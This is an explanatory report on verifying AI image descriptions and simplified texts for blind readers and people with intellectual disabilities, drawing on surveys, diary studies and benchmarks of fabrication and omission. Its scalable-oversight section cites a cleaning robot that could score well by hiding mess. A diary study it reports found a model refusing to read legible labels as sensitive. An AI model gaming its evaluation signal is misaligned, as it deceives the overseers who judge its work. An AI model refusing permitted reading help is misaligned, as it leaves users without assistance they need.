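# Verifying AI-generated alt text and simplified text when the intended readers cannot check them

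## Who can check what

AI systems now write descriptions of images for blind people and simplified versions of documents for people with intellectual disabilities or other reading difficulties. The image or original document is the *source* of such a text, and the person it is for is its *intended reader*. Intended readers often cannot tell whether the text is true to its source. A blind person who hears that a tin contains tomatoes cannot look at the label. Someone who asked for a short version of a tenancy agreement because the original was too hard to read would struggle to search the original for a missing clause. Someone other than the intended reader usually has to do the checking, and for much of what these systems produce, no such person is available.

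### Image descriptions

Blind people generally use computers and phones through a *screen reader*, a program that speaks what is on the screen or sends it to a braille display. A screen reader needs words to convey an image, so web authors can attach a short text, called *alt text* (alternative text), to each image they publish. The *Images Tutorial* from W3C, the consortium that sets the web's technical standards, makes the author responsible for the wording because the right words depend on how the page uses the image. For example, a website about parks may only need to mention a bird briefly, but a website about birds should describe it closely. WebAIM (2025), an American web accessibility organisation, found that nearly a third of the images on the home pages of a million popular websites had missing, questionable or repetitive alt text.

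A *vision-language model* is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. An author can use one to draft alt text. These models also generate *on-demand descriptions*, which an app produces immediately from a user's own photo, usually with no sighted person involved. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* explains that the user takes a picture, the app sends it to OpenAI for processing and returns a description, and the user can then type questions or add more pictures. Microsoft's *Seeing AI* is a free app that reads text, describes photos and identifies products. Some newer tools describe a scene continuously. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026) reported in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur’s AI app helps others ‘see’ the world* that ScribeMe, which runs on Meta's smart glasses, gave a blind 16-year-old a running commentary on the animals during a safari in Kenya.

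AI image description tools are already in routine use. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from July and August 2026, 60.1% of 1,780 respondents said they commonly use AI to generate image descriptions. WebAIM did not control the sample, so it may not represent all screen reader users. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. Among blind and low-vision respondents who used AI descriptions, 51% did so at least once a day. Reading text was the most common use (93%), and 76% used AI to identify details of objects, such as what is in a can.

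### Simplified text

*Plain language* is writing that a general audience can understand. *Easy Read*, also called easy-to-read, is simpler. It uses short sentences, explained words and supporting pictures, and is mainly for people with intellectual disabilities, usually called learning disabilities in Britain. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) characterises intellectual disability by limited cognitive functioning, including difficulty reading and understanding, and an IQ below 70. *What is Easy Read?*, a guide from the British charity AbilityNet, describes a range from standard text through plain language to Easy Read.

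Writing Easy Read by hand takes skill and time. Bott, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts*, note that human simplification is expensive and usually limited to privileged content, and AbilityNet warns that people who need accessible formats often wait a long time for them. Language models are much faster. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Generative AI*, which compared ways to produce education materials for patients with coronary heart disease, recorded 14 hours for the manual version, 0.62 hours with ChatGPT and 0.78 hours with DeepSeek. Those materials were not Easy Read, but the difference suggests how quickly AI could produce more text than the people able to check it can handle. Companies also sell AI tools for Easy Read, such as Photosymbols' EasyMaker. *Improving the health of people with intellectual disability*,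 a review, says these developments have yet to be rigorously tested.

### Fidelity and comprehensibility

One participant in the survey that Hanuschock and Silverman analysed used AI to read the directions on a tube of topical medication and got the answer "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". This is a *fabrication*, content that the source does not support, which many writers call hallucination. An *omission* is content in the source that the reader needs but that is missing from the output. *Fidelity* is how accurately the output conveys the source's content, without false additions or harmful omissions. *Comprehensibility* is how well the intended reader understands the output, whether or not it is true, so the instruction to chew four tablets is highly comprehensible even though it is false.

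Omission is the harder of the two errors to define, because a good simplification leaves things out on purpose. AbilityNet tells writers to drop anything that does not add to the main message, and acknowledges that their choices will inevitably change the document. Bott and colleagues assembled a corpus of texts simplified by trained experts. One Spanish original says that 150 randomly chosen citizens, representing the 27 member states of the European Union, met over three weekends to debate hatred. The simplified version keeps the number, the random choice and the weekends, but omits the member states. In an Italian text, children's right to a life free of discrimination becomes a right to live without being treated badly. Most readers may lose nothing by either change, but a reader who wants to know whether her own country was represented cannot find out from the simplified Spanish text,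 or tell that the original contained the answer.

### Two obstacles to checking

A blind reader has the output but not the source, so they can detect an error only if the description conflicts with something they already know or can find out another way. The participant with the medication knew they were holding a tube, so they could tell that the mention of tablets was wrong. If the answer had been "apply twice a day" when the instructions on the label were to apply it once, nothing in the answer would have seemed wrong. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this inability to confirm visually is one reason blind and low-vision users more often report harm from errors.

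A reader with an intellectual disability may have both the original and the simplified text and still be unable to compare them. The reader would have to read the original, find the passage that matches each simplified sentence, keep both in mind and decide whether they mean the same thing. The simplified text was needed because the original was hard to read. This is an inference from the purpose of Easy Read, so it doesn't show how well any particular reader would do.

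Blind readers and people who rely on simplified text need different help checking AI-generated text. Better access to the source, through a clearer photo or a second view of the object, gives a blind reader evidence, but showing someone the original contract does little if they could not read it.

Abilities vary widely within both groups. In the WebAIM survey, 83.2% of respondents with disabilities reported blindness and 18.0% reported low vision. Someone with low vision might be able to confirm the colour of a box but not read the print on it. In the same survey, 16.9% reported more than one disability and 3.0% reported a cognitive or learning disability, so some people are likely to face both obstacles. AbilityNet points out that some people with learning disabilities cannot read Easy Read and need someone to go through it with them. Other users of Easy Read include second-language speakers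 and people who are stressed or in a hurry, many of whom could compare the simplified text with the original if they had more time or a dictionary.

### Published and on-demand output

An author or publisher can review published output, such as alt text on a web page or an Easy Read leaflet from a hospital, before anyone relies on it. One careful check then serves every later reader, though the author or publisher may not do one.

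On-demand output has no such stage. The app writes the text for one person, often about a photo that nobody else has seen, and that person may act on it within seconds. People also use AI to simplify text this way, with no editor to check the result. In the WebAIM survey, 37.1% of respondents commonly used AI to summarise web pages or documents, and *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”* includes an account of a neurodivergent user who turned to a chatbot for help with a "wall of text" full of legal jargon.

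Apps offer partial substitutes for review. Be My Eyes lets users call a sighted volunteer after receiving a description, which helps if they have a reason to doubt it. The company also tells users not to rely on the AI for medicines, dosages or other safety matters. It advises users who want more detail to type follow-up questions into the chat. The answers can add detail that the first description lacked, but they are a weak check on its accuracy because they come from the same AI system.

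### Checkers and questions

Judging a description involves at least four questions, and the answers can differ: whether the text is true to its source, whether it is complete for the reader's purpose, whether the reader can understand it, and whether it is useful where it appears. WebAIM's *Alternative Text* uses a photo of the astronaut Ellen Ochoa as an example. Beside a paragraph about her career, WebAIM recommends "Astronaut Ellen Ochoa". Where a caption already gives her name and profession, that wording would still be true, but the best alt text is empty because a screen reader would otherwise announce the same words twice.

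The table lists these questions alongside the people and systems that might answer them. A *reviewer* is a person who can see or read the source and checks the output against it. A trained reviewer has also learned to write alt text or Easy Read. The entries are judgements about what each checker can know.

| Checker | True to the source? | Complete for the purpose? | Understandable? | Useful in context? |
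|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Only where an error clashes with other knowledge | Seldom; omissions leave no trace | Yes, the best judge | Partly; knows the need, but not what else the source offered |
| Author | Yes, for familiar material | Knows the intended message, may misjudge the reader's need | Poorly; already knows the content | Yes for published output; absent on demand |
| Trained reviewer | Yes, except for specialist content | Largely, if told the purpose | Can apply guidelines, cannot replace the reader | Largely, if shown the context |
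| Subject expert | Yes, including technical points | Yes for the subject, less so for the reader's situation | Poorly | Partly |
| Second AI model | Partly; fast, but fallible | Can list missing content, less able to say what matters | Can only estimate | Only if it receives the context |

No row covers all four questions. The intended reader comes closest to being indispensable, and AbilityNet advises paying people with learning disabilities to check every Easy Read document. But that check is meant to ensure that the document is easy to understand, so these readers could approve a leaflet that gives the wrong dose.

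Human reviewers also differ in what they know. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes system developers, who might monitor technical functions, from domain experts, who might judge outputs using their knowledge of the field. A pharmacist can confirm a dose but may not know which of the surrounding words a reader will find difficult. The experts in Bott and colleagues' project checked one another's work, but publishers can put the easy-to-read label on a text that no trained person has seen, because the label is not protected.

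A second AI model is the only checker that can look at everything. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) used automated evaluations of readability, completeness and fidelity to rate simplifications by Google's Gemini and to improve the model's instructions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that cheaper AI judges extend oversight to vastly more cases but are less accurate than expensive oversight. The important measure for any checker is its *detection rate*, the share of the errors present that it finds. A second model may also make a *shared error*, a mistake that goes unnoticed because several models or reviewers all make it. If two models misread a worn label in the same way, for example, they will confirm each other. Northern Essex Community College's *Creating Image Text Alternatives* notes that automated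 tests can find missing alt text, but judging whether the text is appropriate requires seeing the image in its context.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers study a general form of this problem under the name *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods for supervising AI output that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers a designer who can evaluate a system correctly, for instance by consulting a human about each situation, but cannot practically do so often. In its example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot would like to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Training has to rely on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot trained on those signals alone could do well by covering the mess.

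Comparing a description with its image, or a leaflet with the original document, takes more work than judging whether the text seems clear and helpful. A confident sentence about an illegible label can seem clear and helpful to the reader.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight differently, as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. This definition also fits a blind person alone with a photo, because the model can process the image and the person cannot see it. It does not fit humanity as a whole, since almost any sighted adult can read the directions on a tube of ointment. The usual worry about superhuman AI is that nobody may be able to tell whether the output is right. The main difference here is that competent checkers exist for alt text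 and simplified text, but they are scarce, expensive or absent at the moment of use.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, attributes the need for scalable oversight to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. A public agency with a thousand leaflets to simplify mainly faces the first problem, while a reader alone with a chatbot's summary of a contract faces the second, even if a lawyer would find the contract simple. Researchers can bring in people with the relevant expertise afterwards to count what the reader missed, an approach related to the "sandwiching" experiments that Bowman and colleagues propose. Less is known about how to extend these experts' judgement to more text than they can check themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which deals with AI-written code and experiments,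 mentions no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between a weaker and a stronger player, whose ratings at the game depend on their general intelligence. Ranking people by general intelligence would not identify the right supervisor for an Easy Read leaflet, because the intended reader is the person best able to judge whether it is understandable, even though they cannot check that it is faithful to the original.

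## Errors in AI image descriptions: kinds, frequency and severity

AI image descriptions can contain four main kinds of error: fabrication, misreading, omission and unwarranted certainty. Their frequency depends heavily on the photo and on what the reader asks, while their severity depends on how the reader uses the description.

### Four kinds of error

Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 users of Be My AI for *Beyond Visual Perception*. One had received a description of an object behind her that the AI had made up. She checked and found nothing, and a sighted person confirmed that the picture showed nothing there. Other fabrications are harmless and plausible. For *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested*, DAISY, an accessible-publishing organisation, tried three AI services on images from a science textbook. One description placed a plant in a garden, but the image showed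 no garden.

*Misreading* means describing something in the image incorrectly, such as giving 6 mg when the label shows 8 mg. Strictly speaking, a misread number is also a fabrication, and many studies count the two together. It helps to separate them because a sharper photo may correct a misread digit but is less likely to remove an invented detail, such as a garden that isn't there.

Even very detailed descriptions can omit things. Xie and colleagues found an example on social media in which Be My AI described eggs in a frying pan in detail, including the broken yolk, but mentioned a piece of eggshell only after the user asked whether there was any.

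*Unwarranted certainty* means presenting a guess as fact. Two of the people Xie and colleagues interviewed were uneasy about descriptions of pets as happy or peaceful, which go beyond what a photo can show. Another said the app had mistaken a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong. A guess presented as fact is an error even if it is correct, because a blind reader cannot tell it from a statement that the image supports.

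Refusing to answer can also be an error. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian prescriptions, annotators mark each field as clear, partial, blurred or not visible. If a model gives a value for a field that is not visible, the test counts it as a fabrication. If the model leaves a blurred or partial field blank, the test counts it as a miss, because a careful human could recover the information.

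*VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models judge answers given to blind users, has a finer classification, with 11 types of failure. Several match the four kinds above, and others concern advice, such as a missing step or an instruction that puts the user at risk. The list also includes irrelevant content, because it makes the user listen for longer.

### The right content depends on the context

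No description includes everything in an image, so a reviewer must decide what the reader needs before calling something an omission. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, give the example of a photo of a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. A description of the gazebo's six sides and domed roof suits an encyclopedia article on gazebos. In an article on sculpture, the same description is accurate but omits the sculpture, which is the reason for including the photo.

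To test how much context matters, one study paired 18 images with Wikipedia articles so that each image appeared in three different contexts. For example, a photo of a church went with the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Sighted people wrote the descriptions, and 16 blind and low-vision people rated 68 of them, with four ratings per description. The raters judged overall quality, how well they could imagine the picture, and whether the details were relevant to the article.

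Imaginability ratings alone were not enough to predict a description's overall quality, because context also mattered. Relevance to the article counted for about as much as imaginability, with coefficients of 0.44 and 0.42 in the statistical model. The sample was small, but sighted raters showed the same pattern. Automatic scores based only on the image and the description miss this effect, so they would rate the gazebo text the same in both articles.

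On-demand descriptions have no surrounding article, so the context is whatever the user wants to know. The app often has to describe the image before it has that information. When one person interviewed by Xie and colleagues photographed a thermostat, Be My AI recognised it but did not give the temperature setting. That description would have been good for someone who wanted to know what was on the wall.

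### The errors users report

For *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2026), Garg, Morgan and colleagues tested four models and, in March 2025, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI to describe images. Respondents rated how often their main tool made various errors when describing products, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently).

| Type of error in the caption | Mean frequency rating |
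|---|---|
| Accurate, but missing critical information | 3.82 |
| Only partially correct | 3.32 |
| Not accurate | 3.24 |
| Includes extra incorrect details | 3.01 |
| Completely made up | 2.66 |

The missing information was often the one thing the person wanted. One respondent trying to find out a lipstick's colour could get everything on the packaging except the colour name. Another wanted to know whether a package held pork chops or neck bones, but the tool identified it only as meat.

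These people knew that something was missing because they had looked for it. A missing warning they had never heard of, or an invented detail that seemed right, would not have affected their ratings. The survey therefore ranks only the errors that people notice, and the true order could be different.

For *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 interactions between eleven blind people and the Be My AI app, first in a laboratory at the University of Maryland and then at home for ten days. Of the 363 interactions from the home diaries, 286 were short exchanges that participants considered successful, 53 did not meet their needs, and 24 were long conversations with mixed results.

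The unsuccessful interactions had three main causes. Often the photo did not contain the information or was too poor to read, particularly with text on packaging, and taking more photos solved 66% of these cases. Some requests were beyond the model's abilities, such as working out the dimensions of a sofa for a user who wanted to buy a cover. In other cases the model made a mistake, as when it gave "February 2024" as the expiry date of a bag of salad, which the user knew could not be right. A few participants accepted wrong answers, so the count of successes probably includes some failures.

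Participants also complained about the length of responses. In the diaries, the median user input in a conversation was 10 words and the median response was 160. The app described the whole photo before users could ask anything, which six of the 11 participants considered a critical limitation. In *AI can describe a picture*, Mirchandani (October 2026) reported on a University of Maryland study that similarly found Be My AI often gave lengthy answers instead of the specific information people needed.

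Kreiss and colleagues found that blind and low-vision raters tended to prefer longer descriptions, but those raters were reading encyclopedia articles, where extra detail helps readers picture the image. With a long description, someone looking for their keys has to hear about all the other objects in the room first.

### Error rates in everyday use

A sighted person has to review the photos to measure an error rate. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this for 551 diary entries in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. Between October and December 2024, twenty blind and low-vision people used an app that the researchers had built on GPT-4o. The app described each photo in one sentence, and users could then ask questions.

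Of the first descriptions, 91.8% contained no fabrication or misreading. However, the scoring did not penalise omissions, and the model could limit its sentence to whatever was easiest to describe. When a user asks a follow-up question, the model has to address the detail they asked about, even if it is hard to describe.

Answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, the model answered 56.6% correctly and another 6.4% incompletely but without saying anything false. It included false information in 22.2% of cases and declined to answer in 10.8%. The rest were mostly technical failures.

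Users most often asked the model to read text, which was one of its least reliable tasks. It gave an answer containing false information to 34.6% of 156 such questions. The errors included wrong cooking times, a wrong address and wrong medication doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The model also declined to answer 28 of the questions, including some about legible letters, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, as on some labels, it still tried to give a confident answer and supplied words it could not see.

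### Error rates for clear and flawed photos

The second study by Garg and colleagues isolates the effect of the photo. Blind photographers cannot easily check whether an object is in focus or in the frame. Two-thirds of the survey respondents who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a description.

The researchers started with VizWiz, a public collection of photos taken by blind people. They kept only photos that at least three of five crowdworkers could caption, and removed any whose product they could not verify themselves. This left 1,859 photos in which a sighted person could identify the product. Of these, 729 had no quality problems and 1,130 were blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise flawed.

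Researchers labelled each photo with the product, brand and variety, such as "low sodium" for a tin of soup. They then captioned every photo with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was the closest to the models behind the apps that respondents used most.

Four people scored all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written which. They accepted spelling mistakes and synonyms, such as "soft drink" for "soda", but failed captions with errors that changed the meaning, such as "grilled chicken" for fried chicken or "12-pack" for a 12-ounce can. On a trial set of 200 captions, the scorers' agreement was 0.859, where 1 is perfect.

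| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

GPT-4.1 failed on 11 of the 729 clear photos (1.5%) and 284 of the 1,130 flawed ones (25%), so a test that used only clear photos would have made it look almost perfect.

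Blur reduced accuracy the most, cutting the odds of a correct caption (the number of correct captions for each incorrect one) by 88.3%. Bad framing cut the odds by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. For GPT-4.1, the researchers' model implies that blur lowered the odds from about 38 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, or from 97% correct to 82%. A second flaw lowered the odds further, but by less than it would have alone. GPT-4.1 was right on 71.1% of photos with both blur and bad framing, compared with the roughly 41% expected if each flaw had had its full effect.

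The 74.9% is not an estimate of the accuracy a user would get at home, because the researchers selected photos that were clearly good or clearly flawed and left out those in between, as well as those that people could not caption at all. Some of the failures are also omissions rather than false information. Llama failed on a box of "Chewy Lemonhead & Friends" sweets because it gave only part of the name. Molmo failed on a carton of O Organics almond milk because it named a different brand, Horizon Organic, apparently after reading the word "organics". Each counts as one incorrect caption, although the first is merely vague and the second could lead someone to buy the wrong milk. The instructions also told the models to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged them to guess.

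### Newer models

These error rates are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may read a blurred label better. The tests of 2026 models below suggest that fabrication and unwarranted certainty persisted, but they do not show how those models perform on blind people's own photos.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used images in which an essential part of an object was missing, and checked whether models reported the part as not visible. No model did so more than 75% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 44.1% of the time. A model that fills in the part it expects could also fill in the missing half of a label. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured overall fabrication rates of 27.7% for GPT-5.2, 26.0% for the older GPT-5 and 32.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The questions in such benchmarks are often designed to be difficult, so these percentages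 are not comparable with those from the diary study.

Holding back when evidence is lacking is a separate ability from reading well. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a study in which researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh tested 13 models on tasks based on a questionnaire for people with visual impairments. Some of the images and videos contained too little information for a reliable answer. Anders Søgaard, one of the lead researchers, said that the models repeatedly gave their most confident answers to the hardest questions.

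*TRAPSBench* (2026) found that test conditions greatly affected how often models abstained when they should have. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained in 8.3% of these cases under one condition and 66.2% under another. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, abstained in 3.9% and 19.3%. Both models almost never abstained when they should have answered, so they could become more cautious without losing many useful answers.

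### Nearly right answers

Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues reported some absurd errors, such as AI tools identifying green beans as spark plugs and a pair of boots as food. Other errors were close to the truth, such as garlic powder described as turmeric or frozen shrimp as frozen chicken. One respondent's tool identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is very allergic to peaches.

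A count of wrong details would rank describing beans as spark plugs as a worse error than describing a tin of pears as peaches. But readers are unlikely to act on the first error, because beans do not feel or sound like spark plugs. The second is harder to notice, because tins of peaches and pears feel the same and either could be in the cupboard. The confusion would be most dangerous if the tin held peaches and the description said pears.

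The danger of an error depends on how likely the reader is to act on it and how much harm follows if they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an absurd answer would cause 100 units of harm to a reader who believed it, but only 1 reader in 100 would. A nearly right answer would cause 20 units, but 90 readers in 100 would believe it. The expected harm per reader is 1 unit for the absurd answer and 18 for the nearly right one.

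The person told to chew tablets from a tube of ointment noticed the mistake because the instruction was absurd. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) describes another participant in the same survey, who used AI to read tax forms and got information that would have caused serious filing mistakes. That participant discovered the errors only by checking with a human.

### A severity scale

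A reviewer could use the four levels below to decide which errors to correct first. The scale is a proposal based on the cases above, not an established standard. The examples all describe the same box of medicine on a wooden table. The label reads "8 mg tablets. Take with food. Use as directed by your doctor."

| Level | If the reader relies on the description | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
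| 1. Trivial | They do nothing differently | "8 mg tablets on a marble worktop. Take with food. Use as directed by your doctor." | Fabricated worktop |
| 2. Wasteful | They soon realise it is wrong or useless, and lose time | "A bottle of shampoo. Massage into wet hair and rinse." | Fabricated product and instructions |
| 3. Misleading | They probably do not notice, and the harm is limited or reversible | "8 mg tablets. Use as directed by your doctor." | Omitted "take with food" |
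| 4. Dangerous | They probably do not notice, and the harm could be serious or lasting | "6 mg tablets. Take with food. Use as directed by your doctor." | Misread strength |

Suppose the reader's doctor has prescribed 24 mg a day, which is three 8 mg tablets. A reader who believes the tablets contain 6 mg will take four and get 32 mg. Yet the level 4 description has only one wrong digit, while the shampoo description is wrong about everything.

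If the digit was blurred in the photo, the level 4 description is also more certain than the photo justifies. A description that said "The strength may be 6 mg or 8 mg; please take another photo" would be only level 2, because the reader loses a minute and knows what to do.

The reviewer has to know what the description is for before choosing a level. The marble worktop is trivial to someone who wants to know the dose, but not to someone looking for the box. The rating can also depend on medical knowledge. Taking some medicines without food causes mild nausea, but with others the effects could be more serious, so a reviewer who does not know the medicine should ask a pharmacist before rating the omission level 3.

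## What blind readers catch unaided

An error is more dangerous when the reader doesn't notice it. Blind readers check AI descriptions by touch, against what they already know, with another photo or app, or by asking someone who can see. They catch many errors this way, but in the experiment that measured this most directly, participants missed about half.

### Explaining away a mismatch

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six Twitter users who were blind or had minimal light perception go through 14 tweets with computer-generated captions. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. They told participants beforehand that some captions would be wrong and that phrases such as "I'm not really sure" meant the algorithm had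 low confidence.

In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that America's best days were behind it. The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant suggested that the skateboarder was an older man, which would fit the message. Although she had said that she only half trusted captions and that her daughter checked photos before she shared them, she thought she would probably have shared this one. Another tweet was about why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The photo showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption described a person with a tennis racquet. One participant guessed that the person was gay, and another expected the linked article to explain the racquet.

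These readers noticed that the caption did not fit the text, which was the only sign of an error available to them, but they then invented a detail that made it fit. This is understandable on social media, where pictures are often jokes or only loosely related to the text, but it means readers treat evidence of an error as a reason to believe the caption.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether different wording would make people more sceptical. They showed ten captioned tweets to 100 people with visual impairments, and randomly assigned each person one of four wordings for the algorithm's confidence. The wording was either positive, giving the chance that the caption was right ("There's an 80% chance that's..."), or negative, giving the chance that it was wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's..."), and it expressed that chance in either percentages or words.

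Four of the captions clashed with their tweets, and all four were wrong. People who saw negative wording trusted these captions less than people who saw positive wording (1.8 compared with 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found them less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 compared with 3.8 out of 5). Both effects were small, and stating the confidence in percentages rather than words made no significant difference. Overall trust in the captions averaged 3.9 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the groups.

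Negative wording also raised helpfulness ratings for captions that fitted their tweets, from 3.8 to 4.0. MacLeod and colleagues considered this ideal, but a caption can fit its tweet and still be false. One of these captions, in a tweet about wildlife photos, described a bear swimming when the picture showed two otters. Another mistook basil on a plate of pasta for broccoli. The wording seems to have made readers rely more on context, which can expose the error when a caption describes a skateboarder in a political tweet, but not when it describes a bear in a wildlife tweet. The confidence scores were also unreliable. The algorithm assigned 98% confidence to a caption that mistook an alligator on a golf course for a horse.

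### Finding half the errors

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, directly measured how many errors people find, which trust ratings do not show. They studied 12 blind and low-vision people in their homes. Each participant received a phone and 15 groceries, including Coke and Diet Coke, two flavours of sparkling water, and jars of dill and oregano. Participants photographed one item at a time, and an app either named it or returned "Don't know", in which case they tried again. They then judged whether the name was correct and how certain they were. They went through all 15 items twice.

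The app was right 76% of the time. The table shows the average results per participant.

| App's answer | Participant's judgement | Average number of trials | Share in which the participant was certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted | 21.83 | 90% |
| Correct | Rejected | 0.83 | 40% |
| Wrong | Accepted | 3.67 | 84% |
| Wrong | Rejected | 3.17 | 76% |

Participants caught an average of 49% of the app's wrong answers, though this varied widely between individuals (a standard deviation of 32 percentage points). When they rejected an answer, they were right about four times in five. Their acceptance was less informative, since about 14% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with about 24% of all the app's answers. They felt nearly as sure about the wrong answers they accepted as about the right ones, so their certainty did little to distinguish the two.

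Participants did not get better at detecting errors with practice during the session. Their detection rate was 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. They decided faster in the second round but were less certain, partly because the app had given the same item different names. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

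In some ways, the experiment made errors easier to find than in everyday life. Participants knew which 15 items were on the table, could handle all of them, and had to judge every answer. Hong and Kacorri also interviewed the same people about the apps they normally used, and in nine of the 20 combinations of person and app, the person never checked the results. But the experiment also included products that felt almost identical, so participants might have caught a larger share of the errors with a different set of groceries.

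Four participants were legally blind but had some useful sight, and at least one used it to judge the answers, so the rate for people with no sight may be lower than 49%. Even limited sight gives a reader some access to the source. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of an app that highlights objects in the camera view for people with low vision, every participant noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlights with what they could see.

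The app in Hong and Kacorri's experiment gave only a short name from a fixed list. A current vision-language model may write a paragraph, which gives readers more chances to notice a conflict with what they know, but also more details to check. Hong and Kacorri expected longer text to make finding errors more complex. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of blind people making 3D models, still describes their inability to confirm AI output independently as a fundamental challenge.

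### Plausible answers

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Xu et al., 2024) compared how 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people rated longer answers to visual questions. The questions and photos came from blind people seeking help. Experienced human describers, GPT-4V (the November 2023 version) and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision each answered them.

Blind raters gave answers from human describers, GPT-4V and Gemini a high average plausibility score of 0.84 out of 1. Sighted raters who could see the photos scored Gemini's answers significantly lower for correctness than the other two. An automatic comparison with reference answers also gave Gemini the lowest score, 0.46, compared with 0.60 for the human describers and 0.68 for GPT-4V.

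Ratings of plausibility and ratings of correctness are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Huh and colleagues found that blind raters tended to consider incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did, and concluded that sighted people working without the photo are poor stand-ins for blind people. Sighted raters may have drawn on their experience of how such objects and photos usually look.

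In interviews, blind raters said that extensive detail made an answer seem more correct and that expressions of uncertainty made them trust it less. Both cues can mislead, as with a question about the expiry date on a packet of dairy-free cheese. The human describer answered that the date was not visible, GPT-4V answered that the image was too blurry, and Gemini gave the date as "06 05 2023". A blind reader comparing the three could easily prefer Gemini's answer, the only one that gave a date.

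Trust was also high in everyday use. In the diary study of GPT-4o by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, participants rated their trust in 446 interactions at an average of 3.76 out of 5. Only 26 received one of the two lowest ratings, typically because the user had discovered that the answer was wrong by acting on it or asking a sighted person. Yet the app gave false information in response to 22.2% of the questions it could have answered from the photo. The ratings cover interactions and the error rate covers questions, but the gap suggests that many false answers went unnoticed.

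### Who reports being harmed

The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* is based on a survey of 1,735 American adults between July and October 2025. Hanuschock and Silverman analysed the 622 who used AI to describe images or read text aloud. Of the 290 blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) said the AI had made a mistake that hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users with other disabilities and 9% of users with no disability.

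Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two reasons: blind users cannot confirm descriptions visually, and they may rely on the tools for riskier tasks, such as reading medical and financial information. A third possible reason is that they use the tools more often. In the same survey, 51% of blind and low-vision users used AI descriptions at least daily, compared with 9% of sighted users.

By a rough calculation, frequency of use alone could explain the whole difference in harm rates between blind and sighted users, even if blind users' tasks were no riskier. Suppose every use carries the same small chance of harm, and 9% of sighted users have been harmed at least once. A group with *k* times as many uses per person would then have a harm rate of 1 − 0.91<sup>*k*</sup>, which reaches 21% when *k* is 2.5. Blind users in the survey had well over three times as many uses as sighted users, if "daily"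 means seven uses a week, "weekly" means one and anything less means one a month.

The survey counts only errors that people eventually discovered, and blind users are less likely to discover them, so this does not show that being unable to check is harmless. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare blind and sighted people who use the tools equally often for similar tasks, and have someone else look for the errors.

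Among disabled users, 59% rated AI descriptions "mostly accurate" and 27% "somewhat accurate", compared with 52% and 36% of nondisabled users. Blind and low-vision people made up nearly two-thirds of the disabled group, so the higher ratings may partly reflect errors they could not see. Frequency of use does not easily explain the difference, since people who use a tool more have more chances to see it fail, but people who find a tool accurate are also more likely to keep using it.

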